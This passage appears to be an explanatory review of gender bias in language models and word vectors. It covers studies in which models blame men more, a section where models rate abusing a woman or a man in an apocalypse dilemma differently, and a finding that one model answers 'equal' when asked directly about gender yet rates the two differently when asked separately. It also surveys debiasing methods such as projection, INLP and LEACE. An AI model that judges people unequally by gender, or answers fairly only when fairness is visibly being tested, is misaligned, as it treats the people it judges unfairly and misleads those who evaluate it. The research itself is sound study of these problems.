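| HyperCLOVA X (for Korean) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

All six models rated women as more emotional in every language, but the gap ranged from almost nothing to five times the human one. The three American models had much larger gaps than the three Asian ones. In Korean, Claude rated women as more emotional on all 16 questions about emotionality.

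The comparison with people is less direct than it looks in the table, because the survey measured how women and men describe themselves, while the models described a stranger. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the human values only as a reference for size. Also, d, like the effect sizes for word vectors, can be large even when the gap is small, if the answers vary little. Four hundred runs of one model may well vary less than four hundred people, so part of the apparent exaggeration may only reflect how consistent the model's answers are.

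Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, found stronger gender stereotypes in people's word associations than in those of three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku). Mistral's were the weakest. They used the words that people and the models gave in response to the same set of about 12,000 cue words. They linked the words into networks and let activation spread from words such as "woman" and "man", much as SentProp spreads scores from its seed words. They then measured how much activation reached 50 stereotyped adjectives, including "emotional" and "forceful".

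In both the human and the Haiku networks, the path from "feminine" to "forceful" ran through more negative words than positive ones. In the human network, the path from "masculine" to "compassionate" ran through mostly positive words. This may mean that women who depart from the stereotype attract more disapproval than men who do, but the evidence is only single paths between a few words.

### Whether models judge men more harshly

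Several studies from 2026 asked models to judge behaviour rather than describe people, and most found that the models judged men more harshly. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour as first-person requests for advice. In one, the writer keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each account had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models replied, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored all the replies.

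In conflicts between partners, the models put the full blame on the writer 23 percentage points more often when the writer was a man than when the writer was a woman. Replies to men also contained 3.3 more words of condemnation on average, while replies to women expressed more sympathy. All ten models showed the gap in full blame, which ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. In conflicts at work or in public, the average gap fell to 6 points, and the models rated the situation as about equally serious for women and men.

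One of the tested models also scored the replies, so the results could be circular. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, and 97.5% of the gaps had the same direction. Human judgement is a stronger check because two models can share a bias. Three people compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the writer's gender, and their majority judgement matched the model's scores in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure.

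In the accounts about partners, the man had wronged a girlfriend and the woman had wronged a boyfriend, so the models may have been harsh on men, protective of women, or both. The gap was smaller in the public conflicts, where the other person's gender was unstated. This suggests that the victim's gender matters, although those conflicts also differed in subject.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the two explanations. They took 11,270 posts, each involving one other party, from r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. A language model rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female writer and male or female other party. Four models then decided whether the writer was to blame.

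| Model | Verdicts that changed | Share of changes favouring women | Odds of blame if the writer is a woman | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

In all four models, the other party's gender affected the verdict much more than the gender of the writer, whose conduct the models were judging. In one post, the writer refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to repay its cost. All four models found the writer not at fault when both were men, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

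The type of couple is unlikely to explain this effect on the verdict. The change did turn a same-sex couple into an opposite-sex one, but making the other party female had about as strong an effect when the writer was a woman, where it turned an opposite-sex couple into a same-sex one.

The odds make the effect look larger than the number of changed verdicts does. If a post has a 1% chance of blame, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises it to about 8.5%, so the usual verdict is still "not at fault". Across all comparisons, changes favouring women exceeded those favouring men by 1.7% to 5.2% of verdicts. In a sample of 50 rewrites, the other party's intended gender was always clear, but the writer's was clear in only 92%, so the effect of the writer's gender may be slightly larger than the table shows.

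These results resemble the "women are wonderful" effect that Caliskan and colleagues linked to word embeddings, but a lenient verdict does not always reflect respect. Sharma and colleagues also asked the models about the other party and found that changing that person's gender could change whether the model judged them to be harmed or in need of protection. A belief that women need protecting fits benevolent sexism at least as well as admiration.

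*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found a similar disadvantage for men in single sentences. It wrote each of 550 sentences in 27 versions that differed in gender and pronoun, and asked models whether each version was fair. The most accurate model was 22.9% more likely to call a sentence unfair when it addressed several men, and 19.6% more likely to call it fair when it was about one non-binary person.

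### Where the pattern breaks down

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models from nine companies on two tasks and found much less agreement. In the first task, the models read misspelt sentences in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and invented a likely writer for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed "boyish" sentences to girls more often than "girlish" ones to boys, though Claude's result was no longer significant without three control sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse, and Qwen never attributed a boyish sentence to a girl. The other five models showed no significant difference.

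In the second task, the models rated how acceptable it is, from 1 to 7, to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each question 50 times. The table shows the average ratings of seven models.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
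| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wherever the table shows a significant gap, the model rated violence against the man as more acceptable. Claude has a very large gap for abuse and none for torture, while Mistral's gap is significant only for torture. DeepSeek and Llama show no gap because they gave the same answer every time, so their results are weak evidence that they treat women and men alike. A related model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, put the full blame on men 24 points more often than on women in the test by Si and colleagues.

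Fifty answers to one question can establish a statistically reliable gap for that wording, but they don't show whether the gap would remain if the question were rephrased. The Reddit test covers thousands of different conflicts, so its results are more likely to hold for new ones.

*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) followed up the dilemmas with other models and compared two ways of asking. When asked directly whether it is worse to harass a woman or a man, most models favoured the answer "equal". One model put 71% of its probability on "equal", but when it rated the two acts separately in the apocalypse dilemma, its most probable answers for the woman and the man were 5.35 points apart. A direct question makes it clear that the topic is gender, so the model may give the answer that people expect. Asking for separate ratings hides the comparison, which makes it the better test of how a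 model treats people when nobody is asking about fairness.

### Multiple choice, rating scales and free text

The answer format can affect the result of a bias test as much as the question does. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small open models 360 questions from BBQ, a standard bias test. One question describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing, then asks who is bad at maths. Llama 8B chose "the girl", the stereotyped and wrong answer, in a multiple-choice version, but in free text it answered that neither was.

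Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Multiple choice pushes a model to pick somebody, while free text lets it avoid the question. Merzlyakova and colleagues used another model to sort the free-text answers, and that model put refusals, vague replies and irrelevant ones in the same "unknown" category as careful answers. A low bias score could therefore come from fair answers or from evasive ones.

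Averaging ratings also hid bias. When the models rated statements such as "The boy is bad at maths", strong answers for and against the stereotype often cancelled out, leaving an average near zero. The 2018 sentiment systems that passed the test for anger had the same problem. The order of the options also changed the scores, so if a test always lists "the man" first, a preference for the first option could be mistaken for a preference for men.

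A Reddit-based test illustrates how much depends on the formula. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, collected 12,000 posts in four languages, with the English ones coming from forums linked to Canada and Australia, such as r/toronto and r/sydney. Three readers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype and whether it was positive or negative. Six models then filled the blanks in each post ten times, choosing between a stereotyped version and one with the other group. The score for a post is

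B = |X − 5| / 5

where X is the number of stereotyped choices out of ten. Eight stereotyped choices give a B of 0.6, but so do two. The score shows how one-sided a model's choices are and not which side they favour.

For gender in English, the average score was 0.200 for positive stereotypes and 0.293 for negative ones, and all six models scored higher on the negative ones. This could mean that the models chose negative stereotypes more often, or equally that they consistently avoided them, as a model might after training to avoid insults. Tossing a coin would give an average of 0.246, because ten tosses seldom split exactly five to five. The average for positive stereotypes is lower than that, which could happen if a model often picks the first option regardless of content, since Sun balanced the order of the options.

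The gender score was 0.200 for Canadian posts and 0.294 for Australian ones. The two sets of posts covered different topics, so the gap does not show that Australian forums are more sexist or that the models treat Australians differently. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are more than two years old.

### Whether internal measures predict behaviour

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the associations inside word embeddings predict the behavior of programs that use them. If they did, researchers could measure the associations once and skip most of these tests. The team measured each embedding with WEAT, the association test for word vectors, then built it into a program and measured the program's errors. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated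 the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may link "she" to the nurse instead of the farmer. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues varied the bias in embeddings by weakening or strengthening their stereotypes. They removed sentences from the training text, such as ones about female housekeepers, or moved words closer together or further apart after training. Across hundreds of trained models, the WEAT score and the errors had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

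This is partly because WEAT compared words for careers and families, while the pronoun test was about occupations. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the tasks themselves, the correlation was moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. A WEAT score of zero did not guarantee fair behaviour, since embeddings with that score still led to a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score on the pronoun test.

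*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence in language models. An internal measure correlated strongly with behaviour when both used the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour when the researchers computed it on a different dataset.

More recent work also gives reasons to doubt that internal measures predict a model's behaviour. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that these measures can disagree with each other, and that an internal score can change while behaviour stays the same. According to Abramski and colleagues, biased decisions are better predicted by associations elicited through prompts, such as asking a model to match words with "Julia" or "Ben", than by measurements of the model's vectors. This may be because responding to a prompt is itself a form of behaviour.

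None of these studies examined the valence of "person" along a sentiment direction. Judging by their results, its valence in an artificial list of twelve attributes is unlikely to predict a verdict on a dispute about rent. For a better test, researchers could record the valence of the words for the other party in all four versions of each r/AmItheAsshole post, and check whether the verdict changes in the posts where that valence changes most.

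## How gendered sentiment is reduced, and what remains

Gendered associations pass from posts into word counts, then into vectors, and then into the text a language model generates. Researchers have tried to weaken them at each stage. Their methods usually improve the score they target, but the associations often still appear in other tests.

### Changing the text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training sentence with the gender words swapped, so that "she is emotional" also appears as "he is emotional". Suppose "emotional" occurs 300 times near "she" and 100 times near "he". After the copying, it occurs 400 times near each. The counts for every other word become equal in the same way, so the PMI difference between "she" and "he" falls to zero. Lu and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to reduce bias about occupations. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models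 via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method preserved performance much better than altering word vectors did, especially in language models.

Swapping changes only the words on a list of gendered pairs. If the list omits "foids", the incel insult for women, every post that uses it is copied unchanged, and the insult still appears near the same words. Swapping also leaves topics the same. A post about a yeast infection in r/trollxchromosomes may contain no gender word to swap, and "soft" in a fashion forum still occurs near the same fabrics. SentProp would therefore produce much the same lists from the swapped text.

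Recommendation letters can still contain information about gender after explicit cues are removed. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) hid the names in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology and replaced all male terms with female ones. They then trained three language models to predict each applicant's gender. The best, DistilBERT, was right 99.9% of the time before the replacement and 63.3% afterwards.

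Because 69% of the letters were about men, always guessing "male" would have scored higher than the second figure, which they describe as well above chance. Averaging the results for women and men is fairer. DistilBERT recognised 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57% compared with 50% for guessing, so the remaining signal is real but weak. Words that pointed to a woman included "delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian", and words that pointed to a man included "respectful", "humble" and "combat". Most of these are praise, so a comparison of average valence could easily miss the difference.

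Alexander and colleagues then masked the most revealing words and retrained the models. DistilBERT's average fell only to 56%, and RoBERTa's rose from 55% to 57%. Llama 2 dropped to 50%, but its other scores suggest it had started labeling every letter male.

Replacing all identity terms with a single neutral token goes further than swapping them. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) reports that this improved a toxic-comment detector's results on an artificial test but made it less accurate on the original comments, because it could no longer distinguish between the groups.

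Rebalancing changes how often each group appears with each label. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) varied this balance in an experiment on dialect rather than gender. The program learned to label tweets in African American English and Standard American English as happy or sad. The experiment measured the gap between the dialects in how often the program recognised the correct sentiment. This gap was 0.45 when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, and still 0.19 when both shares were 50%. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, probably in part because dialect no longer helped predict the label.

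Filtering out unwanted text can also delete a group's own speech. A filter that removed every post containing "troll" would delete friendly greetings in r/trollxchromosomes along with real abuse elsewhere. Using a language model as the filter may not help, since the systems tested on reclaimed slurs often labeled them differently than the communities concerned did. If, for example, a filter removed 1,000 abusive posts about lesbians and 4,000 posts in which lesbians use the same word warmly, the remaining text would contain fewer insults, but outsiders would have written a larger share of the text about lesbians. The filter would also keep a sentence such as "all women are shallow", which contains no slur.

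### Subtracting gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, left the text alone and changed the vectors. From ten pairs such as "she" and "he", they computed a gender direction g of length 1. They then removed the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along it:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

In an invented example, g is (1, 0, 0), and a positive first number means an association with women:

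| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| receptionist | (3, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| mechanic | (−3, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |

Afterwards the three words have no gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues also rescaled each vector to length 1 and moved pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both words in a pair. They did not neutralise words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

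They tested the method on word2vec vectors from Google News by having a program complete analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y". Most of the ten raters judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before the change, and 6% after it. The original vectors paired "doctor" with "nurse", while the new ones paired it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by less than half a point. The method does lose some real distinctions, since "to grandfather a regulation" has a meaning that "to grandmother" lacks.

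The subtraction does little to a word's sentiment. If u is a sentiment direction, the new projection is

w′·u = w·u − (w·g)(g·u)

so valence changes only as far as the gender and sentiment directions overlap. If they are at right angles, "crazy" stays exactly as negative as before.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this method also leaves much of the gender association in place. In the example above, "nurse" and "receptionist" still have a cosine similarity of 0.97 after the subtraction, while "nurse" and "mechanic" have a similarity of 0. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" was associated with women can guess that "nurse" was too.

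They took the 500 words most associated with each gender before the subtraction and had a program sort the altered vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% for the unaltered vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words, and it recovered the original gender association of 88.9% of 4,000 others, compared with 98.3% for the unaltered vectors. Results were similar for a rival method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains vectors so that most gender information ends up in one number that users can drop.

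The clusters reflect the words' meanings as well as stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean towards men but are close mainly because of their meaning. A method that separated them would damage the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg's tests show that a program can still infer the old associations, but they do not measure how much of the remaining closeness results from gender.

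### Linear erasure

Ravfogel and colleagues responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process on what is left. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of a vector's numbers with a threshold. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten chosen by hand, such as "she" minus "he", reduced it only to 80.7%.

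INLP also broke up the two clusters, but a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complex ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The words' neighbours changed less than the clusters did. For occupations, the correlation between a word's original gender association and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Removing dozens of directions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing one well-chosen direction gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed the remaining vectors less. *LEACE* (2023) supplies the theory, proving that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every group. Its method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

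Groups with equal averages can still differ. If two women score −2 and +2 on some scale and two men both score 0, each group averages 0. A linear classifier trained in the usual way would ignore the scale, but the rule "further than 1 from zero" identifies both women. *Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore uses a neural network to find what to remove. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every possible non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. Even the guarantee against linear classifiers covers only the data used to compute the change.

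Researchers tested both INLP and LEACE on short biographies, from which a program guessed each person's profession. The gap in the table is the typical difference between how often the program guessed correctly for women and for men.

| Method, with BERT vectors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
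| LEACE, profession classifier retrained | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Retraining the classifier on the altered vectors undid most of LEACE's improvement. One possible reason is that equal averages over all professions can hide differences within each profession. The following invented valence scores show how:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (80% nurses, 20% surgeons) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
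| Men (20% nurses, 80% surgeons) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Women score lower in both professions, yet the overall averages are equal. The tests that project "person" onto a sentiment direction would have the same problem after LEACE. The average vectors for "male" and "female" phrases would be equal, so their average valence would be equal too, even if differences remained among groups such as young women and old women.

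Correcting the scores within each profession can still leave women and men with different averages overall. If all nurses scored n and all surgeons scored s, the women's average would be 0.8n + 0.2s and the men's 0.2n + 0.8s. These are equal only if n = s, in which case the score no longer distinguishes nurses from surgeons. More generally, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, linear erasure can't protect a trait both overall and within each class while preserving any linear information about the class. They confirmed that the trait leaks within classes in face photographs and chest X-rays, but did not test text.

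### Changing sentiment directly

The methods above remove gender, so a developer who wants to keep "woman" female but make it no less pleasant than "man" has to change sentiment instead. *Contrastive Clustering* (2021) cites a method by Sweeney and Najafian (2020) that uses adversarial learning to reduce the sentiment polarity of demographic terms in word embeddings. Adversarial learning trains a classifier to predict the unwanted property from the vectors, while adjusting the vectors to make the classifier fail. Even when it fails, other classifiers can sometimes still predict the property. Ravfogel and colleagues describe earlier work by Elazar and Goldberg in which new classifiers of the same design often succeeded after the original had failed.

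Huang and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole language models. They first defined a measure of how far the sentiment of a model's text changes when a prompt changes in one respect, such as a person's name, occupation or country:

distance = average over all thresholds t of |p(S > t) − p(S′ > t)|

Here S is the sentiment of text written from the original prompt, S′ is that of text from the changed prompt, and t runs from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of texts, the distance is the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores after each is sorted. If three texts about a woman score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three about a man score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the averages are equal, but the distance is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. Huang and colleagues found a distance of 0.13 between GPT-2's texts about a friend who is a baker and its texts about a friend who is an accountant. The texts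 about the accountant were more negative.

To reduce the distance, they added a penalty during training. One version penalises any difference between the model's internal vectors for the two prompts:

penalty = 1 − cos(h, h′)

This can teach the model to ignore the changed word, so that it writes about accountants and bakers as if they did the same job. The other version first passes both vectors through a sentiment classifier and penalises only differences in the classifier's features. The model can then still tell the jobs apart, but the method is only as good as the classifier.

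Huang and colleagues tested two penalties when training models of about 700 million parameters on news and on Wikipedia. Both penalties reduced the differences in sentiment, and the models still predicted text about as well as before. Stronger penalties made the generated text less relevant to the prompt.

### Effects of post-training

Developers of current models mostly rely on post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows one open model, OLMo 3 7B, through four versions. The base model was trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained it on about 2.1 million instructions with example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final stage of reinforcement learning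 (RLVR) trained it on tasks that a program can check.

Each version wrote short stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that let the model choose it. One program labelled each sentence positive or negative, and another measured regard, or how favourably the text presents the person. A third measure, variety, is how much the content differs between stories from the same prompt.

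The table shows the gap between women and men in each version, in standard deviations, calculated by combining the published coefficients. Positive numbers mean higher scores for women.

| Version | Sentiment, gender stated | Regard, gender stated | Variety, gender stated | Sentiment, gender chosen by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| After SFT | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
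| After DPO | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| After RLVR | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

When gender was stated, the base model wrote about women and men with nearly equal sentiment, and post-training created a gap in favour of women. Sentiment fell for both, but by more for men (1.6 standard deviations by the final version) than for women (1.2). One possible reason for the overall fall is that the prompts asked for any challenges the worker faced, and a model that follows instructions better may describe more of them. Another is that the base model received differently worded prompts. Neither obviously explains why stories about men became more negative than stories about women.

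Variety moved the other way, with stories about women more varied than those about men in the base model but less varied in every later version. Gadhia and colleagues note that earlier research links such sameness to stereotyping. A developer who checked only sentiment and regard would conclude that the finished model favours women, and would miss that its stories about them are more uniform.

When the prompt did not mention gender and the model chose it, the sentiment gap in favour of women did not appear, and after the last training stage sentiment slightly favoured men. The difference between the two settings is statistically significant for sentiment but not for regard. So whether post-training made the model's text more favourable to women depends on whether the prompt mentions gender.

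Post-training also made the model choose women more often. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after SFT, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after RLVR. If the base model chose a woman 50% of the time, the increase after RLVR would raise that to 76%. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model chose women more often than their share of the American workforce. But the pattern across occupations was still stereotyped, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least.

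The training data does not explain the shift. Female terms were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the SFT data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The study covers one fairly small model, and the program that identified the characters' gender was right in 90.5% of the stories where the answer was known. Gender mattered much less than occupation, with a difference in regard of 2.15 standard deviations between teachers and mechanics.

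Gadhia and colleagues cite other recent studies that partly agree with these findings. Timoleon (2025) found that models chose female characters more often than Swiss labour statistics would suggest. Casula and colleagues (2025) found that post-trained models still completed sentences about jobs in stereotyped ways in English and Italian. *How far can bias go?* found that instruction tuning partly corrected how often an earlier OLMo model represented each gender but preserved its occupational stereotypes.

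The gap in favour of women may be related to the harsher judgements of men that several 2026 studies found in finished assistants. Those studies did not test the same models before post-training, so they can't show when the harshness arose.

### Prompts and internal vectors

Users can prompt a trained model to avoid bias without retraining it, but in the self-reflection experiments the relative gap between some pairs of groups grew after such a request. Such a prompt could also improve a model's answers to direct questions about gender without making its separate ratings of women and men any more equal.

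Steering changes a model's internal vectors while it runs, for example by adding a sentiment direction to make its text more positive. Adding the same amount to every text would raise the tone for both women and men and leave the gap between them unchanged. To close the gap, a developer would have to change the vectors for women and men by different amounts, or remove the information that distinguishes them.

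*LEACE* does the second with a method called concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer in turn. The paper tested it on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, not on gender. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. Erasing something a model relies on therefore makes its predictions worse. Erasing gender would probably do less damage, but the model might no longer be able to choose correctly between "she" and "he" when continuing a story about a woman.

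### What users of word lists can do

If researchers who study a forum removed gender from its vectors, they would delete part of what they want to measure. Instead, they need to reduce the errors in their own instruments, starting with the general word list.

*A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) proposes scoring a word's toxicity by how the community uses it. The word "casual" is neutral in a dictionary, but it gets a high toxicity score in posts that urge men to use women for casual sex and then leave them. Like other scores based on context, this one can mislead.

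A community-specific list therefore needs the checks described for "crazy": trying other seed words, drawing new samples of threads, and having people who know the slang read a few hundred posts. These checks take more work than looking up words in VADER, but they don't reduce accuracy, and they can show that a score is too uncertain to use.

### Equal sentiment or accurate description

Researchers also disagree about what a corrected system should do. Some want it to treat groups equally, so that changing "he" to "she" doesn't change the tone of its output. Others want it to describe people and texts accurately, including any inequalities between groups.

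Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend erring on the side of neutrality in word vectors, because software can amplify the inequality it reflects. Suppose two computer science students have web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the vectors place programming closer to male names, a search engine that uses them may rank John's page higher, which makes Mary harder to find and widens the gap that the vectors recorded. This risk is their answer to the argument that word vectors merely reflect society, so reformers should change society instead. They also acknowledge that an association between men and programming could be a useful statistic in some applications.

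Alexander and colleagues warn that removing every gender cue from a recommendation letter would also hide good qualities and important experiences. A reader would not learn about an applicant's humanitarian work or military service, for example, because each hints at gender. Accuracy matters even more in research. Correcting the vectors from r/TheRedPill until women and men had the same associations would make a misogynist forum look fair.

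The choice between these aims depends partly on the kind of harm at stake. Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs or services unfairly, from representational harms, in which it portrays a group in a demeaning way or hardly mentions it. The case for equal treatment is strongest for allocation, because scoring two applications the same loses no relevant information if they differ only in a name. But a summary of what a forum's members wrote would be inaccurate if it showed equal sentiment toward women and men when the posts did not.

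It is harder to decide how a model should assign gender in fiction. Suppose 85% of nurses are women. A model that made 85% of its fictional nurses women would match the workforce, and one that made half of them women would treat the genders equally. A model that always picked the more likely gender would make all of them women, which is neither accurate nor equal. Gadhia and colleagues compare models with labour statistics but say that models need not match them. Huang and colleagues say ideal behaviour is difficult to specify and suggest that laws or regulators might define it. Their method can train a model towards a chosen standard of equal sentiment, but people still have to decide which groups and kinds of text the standard should cover.
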